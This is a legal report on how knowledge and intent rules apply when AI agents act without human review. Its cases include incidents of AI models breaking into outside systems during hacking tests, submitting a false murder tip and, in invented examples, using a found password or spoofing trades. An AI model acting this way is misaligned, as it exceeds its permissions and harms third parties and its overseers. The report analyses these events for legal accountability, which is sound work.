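# Knowledge and Intent in Law When Automated Systems Act Without Human Review

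## What knowledge and intent mean in law, and the gap that automation opens

Under many legal rules, a person is liable only if they had a certain state of mind. Whether a killing is murder or an accident depends largely on what the killer meant to do. An American newspaper that prints a falsehood about a politician owes damages for defamation only if its staff knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Lawyers call this requirement the mental element or, in criminal law, *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind".

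These rules developed around people who act for themselves or through other people. Software now publishes text, answers customers and logs into computers before any person has seen the result. This report calls any such text or action "unreviewed output". Much of it comes from AI agents, which are programs that plan and take actions towards a goal. An AI agent is not a legal person, so when its output defames somebody or accesses a computer without permission, the injured party must seek a remedy from the developer, who built or trained the model, or the operator, who deployed the system, gave it its task and permissions, and runs it. If the rule has a mental element, a court must then decide what that person or company knew or intended.

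### Four levels of fault, and liability without any

The usual American starting point is the *Model Penal Code*, a template criminal statute published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Many state legislatures borrowed from it, as they were meant to. New Hampshire's *General Requirements of Culpability*, for instance, repeats the Code's central sentence almost word for word: a person is guilty only if he acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently, as the offence requires.

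A person acts purposely when causing the result is his "conscious object". In *Borden v. United States* (2021), a case about which crimes count as violent felonies, four justices of the U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of a man who drives straight at a neighbour he hates, wanting to hit him. Acting knowingly is the next, less culpable level. The justices' example was a getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in his path and drives on, although he would have preferred a clear road. He acts knowingly because he is aware that injury is practically certain, "whatever his affirmative desire" (quoted in American Law Institute, 2021).

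Recklessness and negligence both concern risk. A reckless driver knows that his brakes are failing, thinks about the hill and the school at the bottom of it, and sets off anyway. Under the Code he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", in gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do. A negligent driver has the same failing brakes but never noticed the grinding noise that would have sent anyone else to a garage. The danger to the children is identical, and all that separates the two drivers is that one of them saw it. Courts take the difference seriously. The Indiana Lawyer, in *COA: Just running red light not reckless*, reported an Indiana appeal ruling that failing to stop at an intersection, without more evidence, cannot amount to criminal recklessness. (The Code's negligence also requires a gross lapse. In a civil claim for damages, ordinary carelessness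 is usually enough.)

Strict liability requires none of these states of mind. In most places, a driver who exceeds the speed limit commits an offence even if his speedometer reads low and he honestly believes he is under the limit. The Code calls this "absolute liability" and confines it to minor offences and to statutes outside the Code whose makers plainly meant to impose it. Civil law uses it more freely, most familiarly against manufacturers of defective products.

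The levels are ranked, so proof of knowledge always satisfies a rule that requires only recklessness. If a criminal statute does not specify a mental element, the Code by default requires at least recklessness, so negligence is not enough. Australia's federal Criminal Code has the same four levels, with "intention" in place of purpose. English judges use similar words, but no code defines them. Continental European systems draw some of the boundaries between levels differently.

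### A particular fact, at a particular time

Under the *Model Penal Code*, each of these levels describes a person's state of mind about a particular "material element" of the offence, not her general attitude. A material element may be the defendant's conduct, a circumstance surrounding it, or its result. Someone who leaves a restaurant with a stranger's umbrella, thinking it is her own, takes it deliberately but does not know that it belongs to somebody else. Her ignorance of that circumstance is enough to defeat a charge of theft. It would not help her to say she did not know that taking other people's umbrellas is a crime.

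Lawyers analyse automated wrongs in the same way. For a hacking offence, the circumstance in dispute is often the lack of permission to enter a particular computer. For a defamation claim by a public figure, it is the falsity of a particular sentence. A defendant may know a lot about computers, or know that text generators are unreliable, without knowing either of those facts.

The knowledge must also exist when the person acts. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, describes the mental element as the defendant's state of mind "at the time of the act", and acting knowingly as being aware of the facts that make the conduct criminal. If the diner discovers a week later that the umbrella was a stranger's, her mistake does not become theft, though keeping the umbrella from then on might be. The Code stretches knowledge a little by treating a person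 as knowing a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. Wilful blindness, a closely related idea, means deliberately avoiding confirmation of what one thinks highly probable.

Automation separates the act from the knowledge. When an operator starts an AI agent that later publishes a false sentence, the sentence does not yet exist, so nobody can know that it is false. When the agent writes and publishes it, hours or weeks later, the operator may be asleep. The Code defines an act as "a bodily movement", and the operator's last relevant movement was to start the program. If nobody reviews the output, there may be no one who held any belief about the sentence. In a newsroom, by contrast, a reporter wrote the sentence and either believed it or did not. A court can question the reporter, and the rules of attribution may attribute the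 reporter's state of mind to the newspaper.

Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, recounts that MyCity, a New York City chatbot that advised small businesses, told owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Nobody at City Hall had programmed it to give those answers. Farrar also mentions the OpenAI agents that, to their developers' surprise, broke into the platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, describe a general pattern in which no individual "can plausibly be said to have intended the precise act". Just Security concludes that in criminal law, unpredictability arguably shields developers wherever a prosecutor must prove that they acted knowingly or wilfully.

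### General and specific knowledge

Operators do have general knowledge of what their systems do. Anyone who runs a text generator, for example, knows what kind of statements it produces and that some of them will be wrong. Specific knowledge is awareness that a particular statement is false, or that a particular login lacks permission. Many disputes about automated systems depend on whether general knowledge is enough when a rule seems to require specific knowledge.

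An operator can know that an automated run will publish a falsehood without knowing that it will publish one about any particular business. Suppose an agent publishes 1,000 statements, each about a different business, and each has a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious falsehood. The operator should expect about ten false statements. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 statements are clean is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or roughly one in 23,000, so the operator is practically certain, in the Code's sense, that the run will publish some falsehood. But the probability for any one business is still 1 per cent, far below the "high probability" that counts as knowledge.

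Which figure matters depends on how one describes the fact in question. There is a respectable argument for the larger figure, the chance that somebody would be harmed. A man who fires into a crowd need not know whom he will hit, and starting the agent was likewise a single act that was practically certain to harm somebody. But the same reasoning would cover a contractor who digs enough tunnels to be practically certain that some worker will eventually die in one, and courts do not treat that contractor as a knowing killer. They consider whether the risk was justified and what precautions the contractor took, which are questions about recklessness and negligence.

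Both arguments came up in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia trial court decided in May 2025. ChatGPT had given a journalist a false statement that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes Walters's argument that OpenAI knew its product "had a proclivity to invent lies but left the system online". Walters argued that this was reckless disregard of the truth. OpenAI answered in a court filing that it had "no knowledge of Plaintiff nor of the specific statements".

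The court sided with OpenAI. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the judge found no evidence that "anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that this output would probably be false, and held that only such evidence could prove actual malice, the American term for knowing or reckless falsehood. In passages that Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) reproduces, the court also found that general knowledge did not establish negligence, reasoning that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Otherwise a developer would be strictly liable for every error, no matter how much care it took.

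The Walters decision is still weak authority, because the journalist never believed the output, Walters conceded that he had suffered no damage, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert on the company's efforts to reduce errors. Goldman thinks such a weak case offers only limited insight into when developers might be liable.

The distinction between general and specific knowledge is older than generative AI. Its best-known American statement is the Second Circuit's *Tiffany (NJ) Inc. v. eBay Inc.* (2010), on counterfeit jewellery that sellers had listed on eBay. eBay appeared to concede that it knew in general that fakes were on sale. Tiffany had sent demand letters that identified no particular sellers. It had also sent thousands of notices about individual listings, and eBay took those listings down. The court held that eBay was not liable for the remaining fakes, because the law required knowledge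 of "which particular listings" were infringing. It added that a company that suspects wrongdoing may not protect itself by looking the other way.

For some claims, even specific knowledge is not enough. Cox, an internet provider, received more than 160,000 notices linking its subscribers' connections to copyright infringement, and a jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court rejected liability in March 2026 because Cox had neither induced the infringement nor offered a service tailored to it, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). That form of liability depends on intent, and "mere knowledge" that customers will infringe does not establish intent, according to the opinion as quoted in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability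 for Contributory Copyright Infringement*.

An operator of an AI agent should be cautious about relying on eBay and Cox, because those companies were defending themselves against liability for what their customers did. The operator set the agent's task, and no other person wrote the review or typed the password.

General knowledge also matters much more where the rule is about risk. Just Security discusses *People v. Knoller*, a California case about a woman whose two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their apartment building. She had received repeated warnings, and the dogs had threatened people and other animals or got out of control about thirty times. The state's highest court held that the form of malice needed for second-degree murder required awareness that her conduct endangered another person's life. She did not have to know which neighbour the dogs would attack, or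 when. But she knew about the danger from these two dogs, which is far more specific than knowing that dogs sometimes bite. On this reasoning, an operator that had already seen its own agent invent thirty criminal convictions would be closer to Knoller's position than to OpenAI's.

No appellate court has settled how far that reasoning extends to generated text. The activist Robert Starbuck alleges that Google kept publishing its AI's falsehoods about him after its executives and lawyers had actual knowledge of them. Walters could not allege such specific knowledge. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog by law professors, suggested that this might be enough for actual malice if proved. In July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court judge in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) refused to dismiss the suit, though Claims Journal (2026) reported that she left the novel questions for later.

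### An invented case

The following facts are invented, and each area of law treats them differently.

A small firm runs a website that reviews local businesses, using an AI agent built on another company's model. Every night the agent researches businesses in the area, then writes and publishes reviews that nobody at the firm reads. The firm knows that such systems sometimes get facts wrong. One night the agent publishes a review falsely stating that a named builder has a conviction for fraud. While researching that night, it also finds a password and uses it to open a supplier's private database without the supplier's permission. Nobody at the firm told the agent to do either thing. The firm learns of both nine days later, when it receives a complaint.

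Courts and legislatures can respond to such a case in four ways. They can ask what the people who designed or released the system knew or intended at the time. They can combine what a company's people know with what its records contain, and treat the total as the company's knowledge. They can judge the company by what it does after it receives notice, which here is the complaint on the ninth day. Or they can drop the mental element and impose liability regardless of what anyone knew.

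## Whose state of mind counts: the designer, the releaser and the company

Courts first dealt with unreviewed computer output in contract cases, because insurers and shops let computers issue documents and accept orders long before companies deployed chatbots. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst et al* (1972), the Tenth Circuit considered a car-insurance policy that a computer had reinstated with coverage starting at the wrong hour.

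Bockhorst, a Kansas driver, let his State Farm policy lapse in August 1969. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October, he had an accident in which a pedestrian died. Later that morning he posted a cheque for a new premium and told State Farm's local legal agent about the accident. The agent forwarded the cheque to the regional office but didn't mention the accident or when he had received the payment. The office's computer, without either fact in its input, issued a notice reinstating the policy from 12:01 a.m. that day, before the accident.

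State Farm denied that it had agreed to pay. Under Kansas law a company waives a right only if it gives the right up intentionally, knowing all the facts, and State Farm blamed, in the court's paraphrase, "the inexorable processes of a computer". The Tenth Circuit rejected this argument. Judge Murrah wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." A claims adjuster and a claims superintendent knew about the accident by 6 October, four days before the company posted the notice, and the department that processed the cheque could not plead ignorance of what the claims department knew.

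The ruling is narrower than that line suggests. State Farm's employees knew all the relevant facts before the notice went out, and the legal agent could have kept the cheque out of the computer by mentioning the accident. The judges did not have to decide what the company would have known if nobody working for it had heard about the pedestrian's death.

American courts no longer have to look for such an employee when the only issue is whether a contract exists. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has adopted, allows two parties to make a contract through their "electronic agents". In the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, the rule applies "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An electronic agent is a program or other automated means, which the drafters regarded as a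 tool of whoever uses it. According to their official comment, the necessary intention comes from "the programing and use of the machine". A bookshop that puts an ordering program online therefore intends, in advance and in general, to make whatever sales the program makes.

Contract law could take this step easily because it never depended much on private thoughts. Gervais and Nay cite *Lucy v. Zehmer*, in which a Virginia farmer signed away his land and later said that he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious intent to sell. By the same reasoning, a program can make a contract even though it has no private intent. Section 14 is little help with defamation or fraud claims, which depend on what somebody believed. Even within contract law, the statute does not change the rules on mistake, under which a court may have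 to decide what one party knew about the other's error.

### What the programmer knew

That question reached the Singapore Court of Appeal in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), after two trading programs had made trades on extraordinary terms overnight. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also did about 98 per cent of the market-making on it, placing the standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market liquid. On 13 April 2017 its staff changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that generated those offers. The program stopped placing new ones, and the list of open orders shrank over six days.

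B2C2, a trading firm, calculated its prices from the twenty best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who had written nearly all of its software, had foreseen that there might one day be no orders to calculate from, so he had added a fallback price for selling ether. He first set it at "a very high number" of bitcoin per ether, then at 50, and finally at 10. The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04.

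On 19 April the thin order list caused Quoine's system to calculate that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans. The system automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available, which was Boonen's fallback price. Thirteen trades went through at 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would normally have sold for about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

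Quoine's main defence was that its customers had been mistaken about the price. In Singapore, such a mistake makes a contract void if the other side actually knew of it. If the other side didn't know but ought to have known, a court can set the contract aside only if that side also behaved unconscionably. Neither B2C2 nor the customers knew that the trades were happening. The judges quoted two commentators, Low and Mik, who had pointed out the awkward result that a trader who leaves everything to software could never know of a mistake, however glaring, and so would escape the doctrine. Low and Mik also thought it unrealistic to credit a programmer with knowledge of an error that had not yet happened.

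The majority considered what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the contract was made. So if Boonen had learned of the fault on 18 April and left the program running to profit from it, the court would have counted that knowledge against B2C2. As the Singapore Court of Appeal observed, "Programmers are not expected to be prophets". He did not have to foresee the particular error, and knowledge of a type of mistake would be enough. The judges would have found against B2C2 if Boonen had known, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his fallback price, and had set it to take advantage of such a trader.

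He had not. The trial judge had accepted that Boonen set the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen thought a sale at that price unlikely and had not considered in any detail how one might happen. The trial judge called this the most troubling aspect of the case, and described the programming as opportunistic but not sinister. The majority also held that the customers were not mistaken about the terms of the trades, but had wrongly assumed that Quoine's platform would work.

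Lord Mance, a retired UK Supreme Court judge sitting in Singapore, dissented, objecting that the majority's test was nearly impossible to meet. Boonen would have had to foresee these very trades, or believe that any sale at his price must result from an error. Lord Mance also objected that the test left out the state of the market that night, which any human trader would have noticed. When B2C2's staff saw the trades the next morning, they sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Lord Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. He would have let Quoine undo the trades, since nobody suggested that this would harm any third party. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote. The majority thought it artificial to imagine a human inspection that both sides had agreed to do without.

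Lord Mance's test is attractive where no programmer foresaw anything, because a court can apply it without finding that anyone held a particular belief. It suits a dispute over whether one side may keep a windfall. It would be a poor way to decide whether somebody lied or acted maliciously, because it would credit a defendant who had been told nothing with the reaction of someone who had been told everything.

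### Intent in the design of a program

A programmer can also be convicted on the basis of his own intent. In *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a three-year prison sentence for "spoofing", which means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can accept it. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017), Coscia was the first trader convicted under the statute that bans spoofing.

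Coscia had commissioned two programs to trade futures for him. In one cycle, the software offered to sell five copper contracts at slightly above the market price. It then placed large orders to buy at rising prices, which other traders' programs registered as heavy demand. Once somebody had bought the five contracts, it reversed the trick with large orders to sell, bought five contracts back more cheaply and cancelled the large orders. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. Over ten weeks in 2011, the programs placed more than 450,000 large orders and earned him $1.4 million.

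The statute required an intent to cancel at the moment of placing each order, and Coscia could not have consciously thought about each of 450,000 orders. Prosecutors proved his intent from the programs' design, supported by other evidence. The programs cancelled the large orders after a few milliseconds, when the small order was filled, or as soon as anyone began to fill a large one. When regulators asked why only the large orders had these cancellation rules, Coscia replied, "That's just how it was programmed." Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, testified that Coscia had asked for something "like a decoy" that would "pump" the market. On the Chicago exchange, other traders filled about 36 per cent of Coscia's small orders and 0.08 per cent of his large ones.

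Coscia pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98 per cent of their orders. The Seventh Circuit replied that a lawful trader intends an order to be filled under some conditions, whereas Coscia had designed his large orders to avoid being filled. The court added that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved spoofing. The cancellation rules were powerful evidence because Coscia had asked for a decoy and Park had written one. Boonen's fallback price was also coded deliberately, but the evidence provided an innocent explanation.

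### When a trained model chooses its own steps

Both courts could infer what a person had wanted from what the software did. In *Quoine*, the majority explained that this was possible because B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, and could not develop its own responses to new conditions. It sold ether at 10 bitcoin because Boonen had entered that number.

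The second property is the important one. An engineer can configure a language model to give the same answer to the same question every time, but nobody will have chosen that answer. In training, a developer adjusts billions of numerical values until the model performs well on examples, and none of these values corresponds to a decision to call a builder a fraudster. An AI agent built on such a model also selects intermediate steps that its operator never listed. The trial judge in *Quoine* anticipated this problem but left it for a later case. He expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

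A practitioners' article on Mondaq describes a hypothetical small trading firm that trains an AI agent to maximise returns and programs it to obey securities law. Unknown to the firm, the training material includes a version of the US statutes from before 2010, when Congress expressly banned spoofing. The agent therefore treats spoofing as legal and spoofs extensively. Its orders could look exactly like those in *Coscia*, with the same lopsided cancellations, but nobody at the firm gave the instruction for a decoy that Coscia gave Park. The article argues that the people at the firm were at worst negligent, which is not enough for the crime.

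*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches several subordinate agents, which copy protected material on a large scale. The user's request was lawful and general, and the copying happened two steps away from it. Some scholars would fill the resulting gap in intent by looking to the AI agent's own behaviour, but that would be a new rule.

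A court can still examine the operator's own conduct, which includes writing the instructions, granting the permissions, seeing or ignoring the test results and deciding to keep the system running. An instruction to place orders and withdraw them before anyone can accept them would be as damning in plain English as it was in Coscia's code. Releasing a program can also be a sufficient act for liability. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-spreading program did far more damage than he had intended. If the *Quoine* period applies, an operator who learns what its agent has been doing cannot rely on earlier ignorance to excuse what the agent does afterwards.

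*Quoine* is harder to apply when different companies build and run the software. Boonen was both B2C2's programmer and its director, so the courts did not have to choose between the two roles. The trial judge thought the relevant knowledge was the programmer's and could not be that of "the person who turns it on". The appeal judges referred more loosely to the programmer "or the person running the algorithm". In the invented case of the review website, the developer trained the model, while the small firm wrote a few paragraphs of instructions and set a nightly schedule. The developer's engineers may know a lot about the model's error rates, but they do not work for the firm, and under ordinary rules of attribution a court has no reason to treat their knowledge as the firm's.

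### A letter with no decision behind it

An organisation that runs a computer sometimes benefits when no human thought lies behind what the computer did. Australia's best-known example is the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The article *‘It is a bad look’* recounts that the tax office had assessed Mr Pintarich for about A$1.1 million, including about A$300,000 of interest. He asked the office to waive the interest. In December 2014 it sent him a computer-generated letter with the Deputy Commissioner's name printed at the bottom. The letter appeared to agree that about A$839,000 would settle the whole debt.

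In May 2016 the office made what it regarded as its real decision, and required Pintarich to pay interest that the letter had apparently waived. He argued that the office was too late, because the official had already used the power to waive and could not use it again. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), the first judge found that neither the letter nor the circumstances showed the deliberation that such a decision required. Two of the three appeal judges agreed. They held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it, and that the letter, which came from a bulk template, was only the outward expression.

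Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with how officials now make decisions, sometimes with little or no human thought, and that an agency should not be able to disown a letter by pointing to what an official had not thought. A taxpayer sees only the letter. The Tax Institute (2018) reported that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal that October. Lian reported for the accounting press that tax commissioners then had to answer questions about the case in the Senate, and that a senior tax officer conceded it was "a bad look".

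State Farm had made much the same argument about its reinstatement notice and lost. The cases ended differently partly because State Farm's claims staff knew the facts, and partly because different kinds of law applied. In *Pintarich*, Parliament had given the power to waive interest to a particular official, and the judges were deciding whether that official had used it. A private company, by contrast, makes promises through whatever it sends out. *Pintarich* would be a weak defence for a shop whose chatbot offers a refund, because contract law has never required the shop to deliberate.

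### From an employee's mind to the company's

Most operators are companies, and a company has no mind of its own. US courts usually rely on *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the superior answer"), which makes an employer liable for wrongs that its employees commit within the scope of their work. The Supreme Court extended the principle to crimes in 1909, in a case against the New York Central railroad that Mukherjee and Chang discuss. A prosecutor usually has to show that an employee, who can be quite junior, committed the offence while doing the job and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company.

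An AI agent that does an employee's former job is still not an employee for the purposes of *respondeat superior*. The American Law Institute's restatement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, incapable of being a legal agent. More importantly, the doctrine attributes an employee's guilty mind to the employer, and an AI agent has no guilty mind to attribute. The Mondaq article quotes a 2009 appeal ruling against Philip Morris, under which corporate criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". It then gives the hypothetical example of a struggling hospital whose AI agent, instructed to maximise receipts and obey the law, begins to inflate the bills it sends to the government. Health care fraud requires a knowing and wilful scheme, and no employee in this example had one.

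Gervais and Nay are more optimistic. They argue that the law can attribute an AI agent's conduct to the people behind it through existing doctrines, such as *respondeat superior*, without treating the software as a person. Agency law already binds businesses to acts they neither foresaw nor wanted. The argument works well for conduct, since a court can easily treat the inflated bills as the hospital's, or the review as the website's. But attributing the bills to the hospital does not establish that the hospital *knew* they were inflated, unless a court is willing to say that the software knew. Gervais and Nay would say so for some legal purposes, but a criminal court could not under the rule in the Philip Morris case.

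English criminal law starts from a much narrower position. Under its "identification doctrine", a company has a guilty mind only if a person who counts as the company has one. In the leading case, *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass* (1971), a store had advertised washing powder at a reduced price but had only full-price packets on the shelf, because the manager had failed to check. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and "another person" was at fault. The House of Lords held that the store manager was another person. He was one of several hundred, and only those who controlled the business from the top were its "directing mind and will".

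The identification doctrine favours large companies, where the directors are furthest from the work. The Privy Council loosened it in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), an appeal from New Zealand. Two investment managers had used their company's authority to buy a large stake in a listed firm without telling the board. By statute, a company that bought such a stake had to disclose it as soon as it knew it held one. Lord Hoffmann held that a court should work out whose knowledge the particular statute was meant to cover. Under this statute, that was the person who had bought the stake with the company's authority. Otherwise a board could avoid the duty by taking as little interest as possible in what its managers bought.

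The concern behind that reasoning also applies to AI agents, since an operator can take as little interest as possible in what an agent does. But in *Meridian*, a human made the purchase and knew what he had bought. If an AI agent makes the purchase, a court could look instead to the knowledge of whoever authorised the agent, but that person may know only that it buys shares.

Parliament has since widened the group of people whose crimes can be attributed to a company. Under section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, in force since December 2023, a company commits an economic crime such as fraud or money laundering if a "senior manager" commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager plays a significant role in running the whole business or a substantial part of it, so a regional head may qualify where previously only the board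 did. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced by the government in February 2025, contained a clause extending the rule to every kind of offence, so for conduct in 2026 a lawyer needs to check whether the wider rule was in force on the day. Both versions require the senior manager to have personally committed the offence, including its mental element. If a manager approved an AI agent but neither knew nor intended what it later did, the manager has not committed a crime that requires knowledge, and therefore the company has not committed one either.

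### Adding up what employees know

All these rules require one person to have a complete guilty mind, but in a large organisation the relevant facts may be spread among several people. American banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the bank had not reported withdrawals by a customer who repeatedly took out more than that in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. Some employees knew about the withdrawals, while others understood the reporting rule. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one fact and a second employee knew another, the bank knew both. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide their work into small pieces and should not escape liability because they have divided their knowledge as well.

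This is the theory of collective knowledge, and *Bockhorst* had already used something like it in a civil case when it held one hand of the company "charged with what the other hand knows". Critics accept that a company can know separate facts through separate people, but they object to treating the total as a guilty mind. If one clerk knows that a bill claims for an hour's treatment and another knows that the patient left after ten minutes, adding the two together means the company "knows" the bill is false, although nobody in it has been dishonest. In a 2010 case against Science Applications International Corporation, the D.C. Circuit refused to let the government use this method to prove fraud on public funds, because it would amount to a loose form of constructive knowledge that Congress had not enacted.

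In a 1997 article on the "mythology" of aggregate corporate knowledge, Hagemann and Grinstein argued that even *Bank of New England* does not support the broad theory of collective knowledge. The offence had to be wilful, and the appeals court relied on the bank's flagrant indifference to its reporting duties to establish that. They therefore read the case as one about wilful blindness. Their reading is persuasive, and it means that collective knowledge can prove a company had the facts, but its bad intention must still be shown in some other way.

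Either way, the theory adds up what *people* know. When the review website's AI agent invented a conviction for the builder, none of the firm's employees knew any part of the truth about him, so there was nothing to add up. The theory would matter more at a larger operator where one engineer had seen the agent fabricate criminal records in testing and a product manager knew that it was about to write about named businesses.

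### Intent in the systems a company adopts

Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, has proposed a model of "systems intentionality", in which a company's intentions are found in the systems, policies and practices that it adopts and operates. A system is a way of coordinating steps towards an end. A court can therefore examine what a business process is set up to achieve, and treat a company that knowingly runs the process as intending that result, without having to find a director who wanted it. If a lender's procedures charge dead customers month after month and route every complaint to an address that nobody checks, those procedures are evidence of what the lender intends.

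The most important test of the model was the High Court of Australia's decision in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). The company traded as Captain Cook College and sold online vocational courses, for which students could take out government loans. Neilson (2024) reported in *High Court decision a ‘game changer’ for corporate fraudsters* that the college removed safeguards from its enrolment process to obtain more public funding. It had previously telephoned new students to check that they understood what they were signing, and had withdrawn inactive students before they owed any money. After it stopped, many people incurred debts for courses they did not pursue. The college failed to overturn a finding that it had engaged in unconscionable conduct, which Australian consumer law prohibits.

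How far the judges adopted Bant's model is less clear than the result. Bant (2024) told general readers in *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* that the court had found that companies think and act directly through their systems. Cheong's article on English corporate law is more specific, reporting that Justice Gordon expressly adopted a systems-based approach and that Justices Steward and Beech-Jones supported the relevant reasoning. Justice Edelman wrote separately, and Bant's own record at the University of Western Australia lists him with Gordon as having cited her model and decided consistently with it. At most, then, four of the seven judges adopted the model, with differences between them.

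The law firm Sparke Helmore advised its clients that a company can act unconscionably through a system that creates a foreseeable risk, whether or not the company intended the risk to come about. If that is right, the judges went further on corporate intent than the case required. Bant (2024), in *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability*, noted that Gordon and Edelman had arguably framed their reasoning broadly enough for civil and criminal law generally. Their language is that broad, but a court trying a fraud or hacking charge would still have to decide whether to apply the reasoning there. Cheong starts from the premise that English law has no stable framework for fault that is spread across an organisation.

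This theory is the most promising one for claimants against operators of AI agents, because it rests on decisions about the system, such as automating a task or removing human review, and does not depend on anyone having read the output. Suppose the review website had once required an employee to approve any allegation of crime, but dropped the step because it delayed publication. A judge who followed Gordon could compare that with the college's abandoned telephone calls and infer that the firm was content to publish unchecked accusations. That attitude resembles recklessness, but it falls some way short of knowing that the builder had no conviction.

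The method also has the same weak point as the programmer's-mind approach in *Quoine*. The college's enrolment process did what a profit-seeking designer would expect, but a trained model's rare false statement serves no purpose of the operator's, and an invented conviction is as likely to lose the website money as to make any. The supplier's database is a harder case still, because the result could depend on how the firm set up its agent. If the firm had given the agent broad permissions and rewarded it only for finishing the job, a court might call the intrusion a product of the system. If the firm had forbidden the agent to use any password it had not been given, but it did so anyway, the system would be evidence that the firm intended to prevent the intrusion.

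## Records, alerts and complaints that no person has read

An AI agent usually logs its steps, so evidence of a wrong can be on the operator's servers for months before anybody reads it. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic was both the model's developer and its operator. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent small tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. On the night of 18 July 2026, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, writing in part, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The page contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

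Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it, and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

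For ten weeks, the Philadelphia police and Anthropic each had a record of the same false statement about a murder, and apparently nobody at either organisation knew of it. Actual knowledge requires awareness, not just possession of a file. It would therefore be odd to say that the detectives had actual knowledge of the tip in August, and by the same standard Anthropic had none either. An unread record can still lead to liability, depending on what its owner had reason to expect in it and why nobody opened it.

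### Logs that nobody opened

Anthropic had already discovered from its stored logs that summer that models had done something more serious, entering the real systems of outside organisations during its hacking tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a simulated network and find hidden information. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Within two days of starting to look, staff identified three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

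The first search also overlooked a batch of transcripts containing a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic found the batch in August while collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious. Having people review them instead would have been impractical. At a minute each, one reader would have needed about 77 working years.

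A later section covers liability for the intrusions under hacking law. Anthropic says that neither it nor its testing partner knew about the open connection until the July review. If that is right, a court could at most find constructive knowledge, meaning that the company should have found out. That finding would depend on how much reason the company had to look, and the reason became much stronger on 21 July. A court would have more grounds to find constructive knowledge if a company running similar tests left its transcripts unread throughout August than if it had left them unread in May.

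### Alerts that nobody checked

An alert differs from an ordinary log entry because a program has already flagged the item as suspicious. Even so, the numerical evidence often does not justify concluding that the operator knew, or effectively knew.

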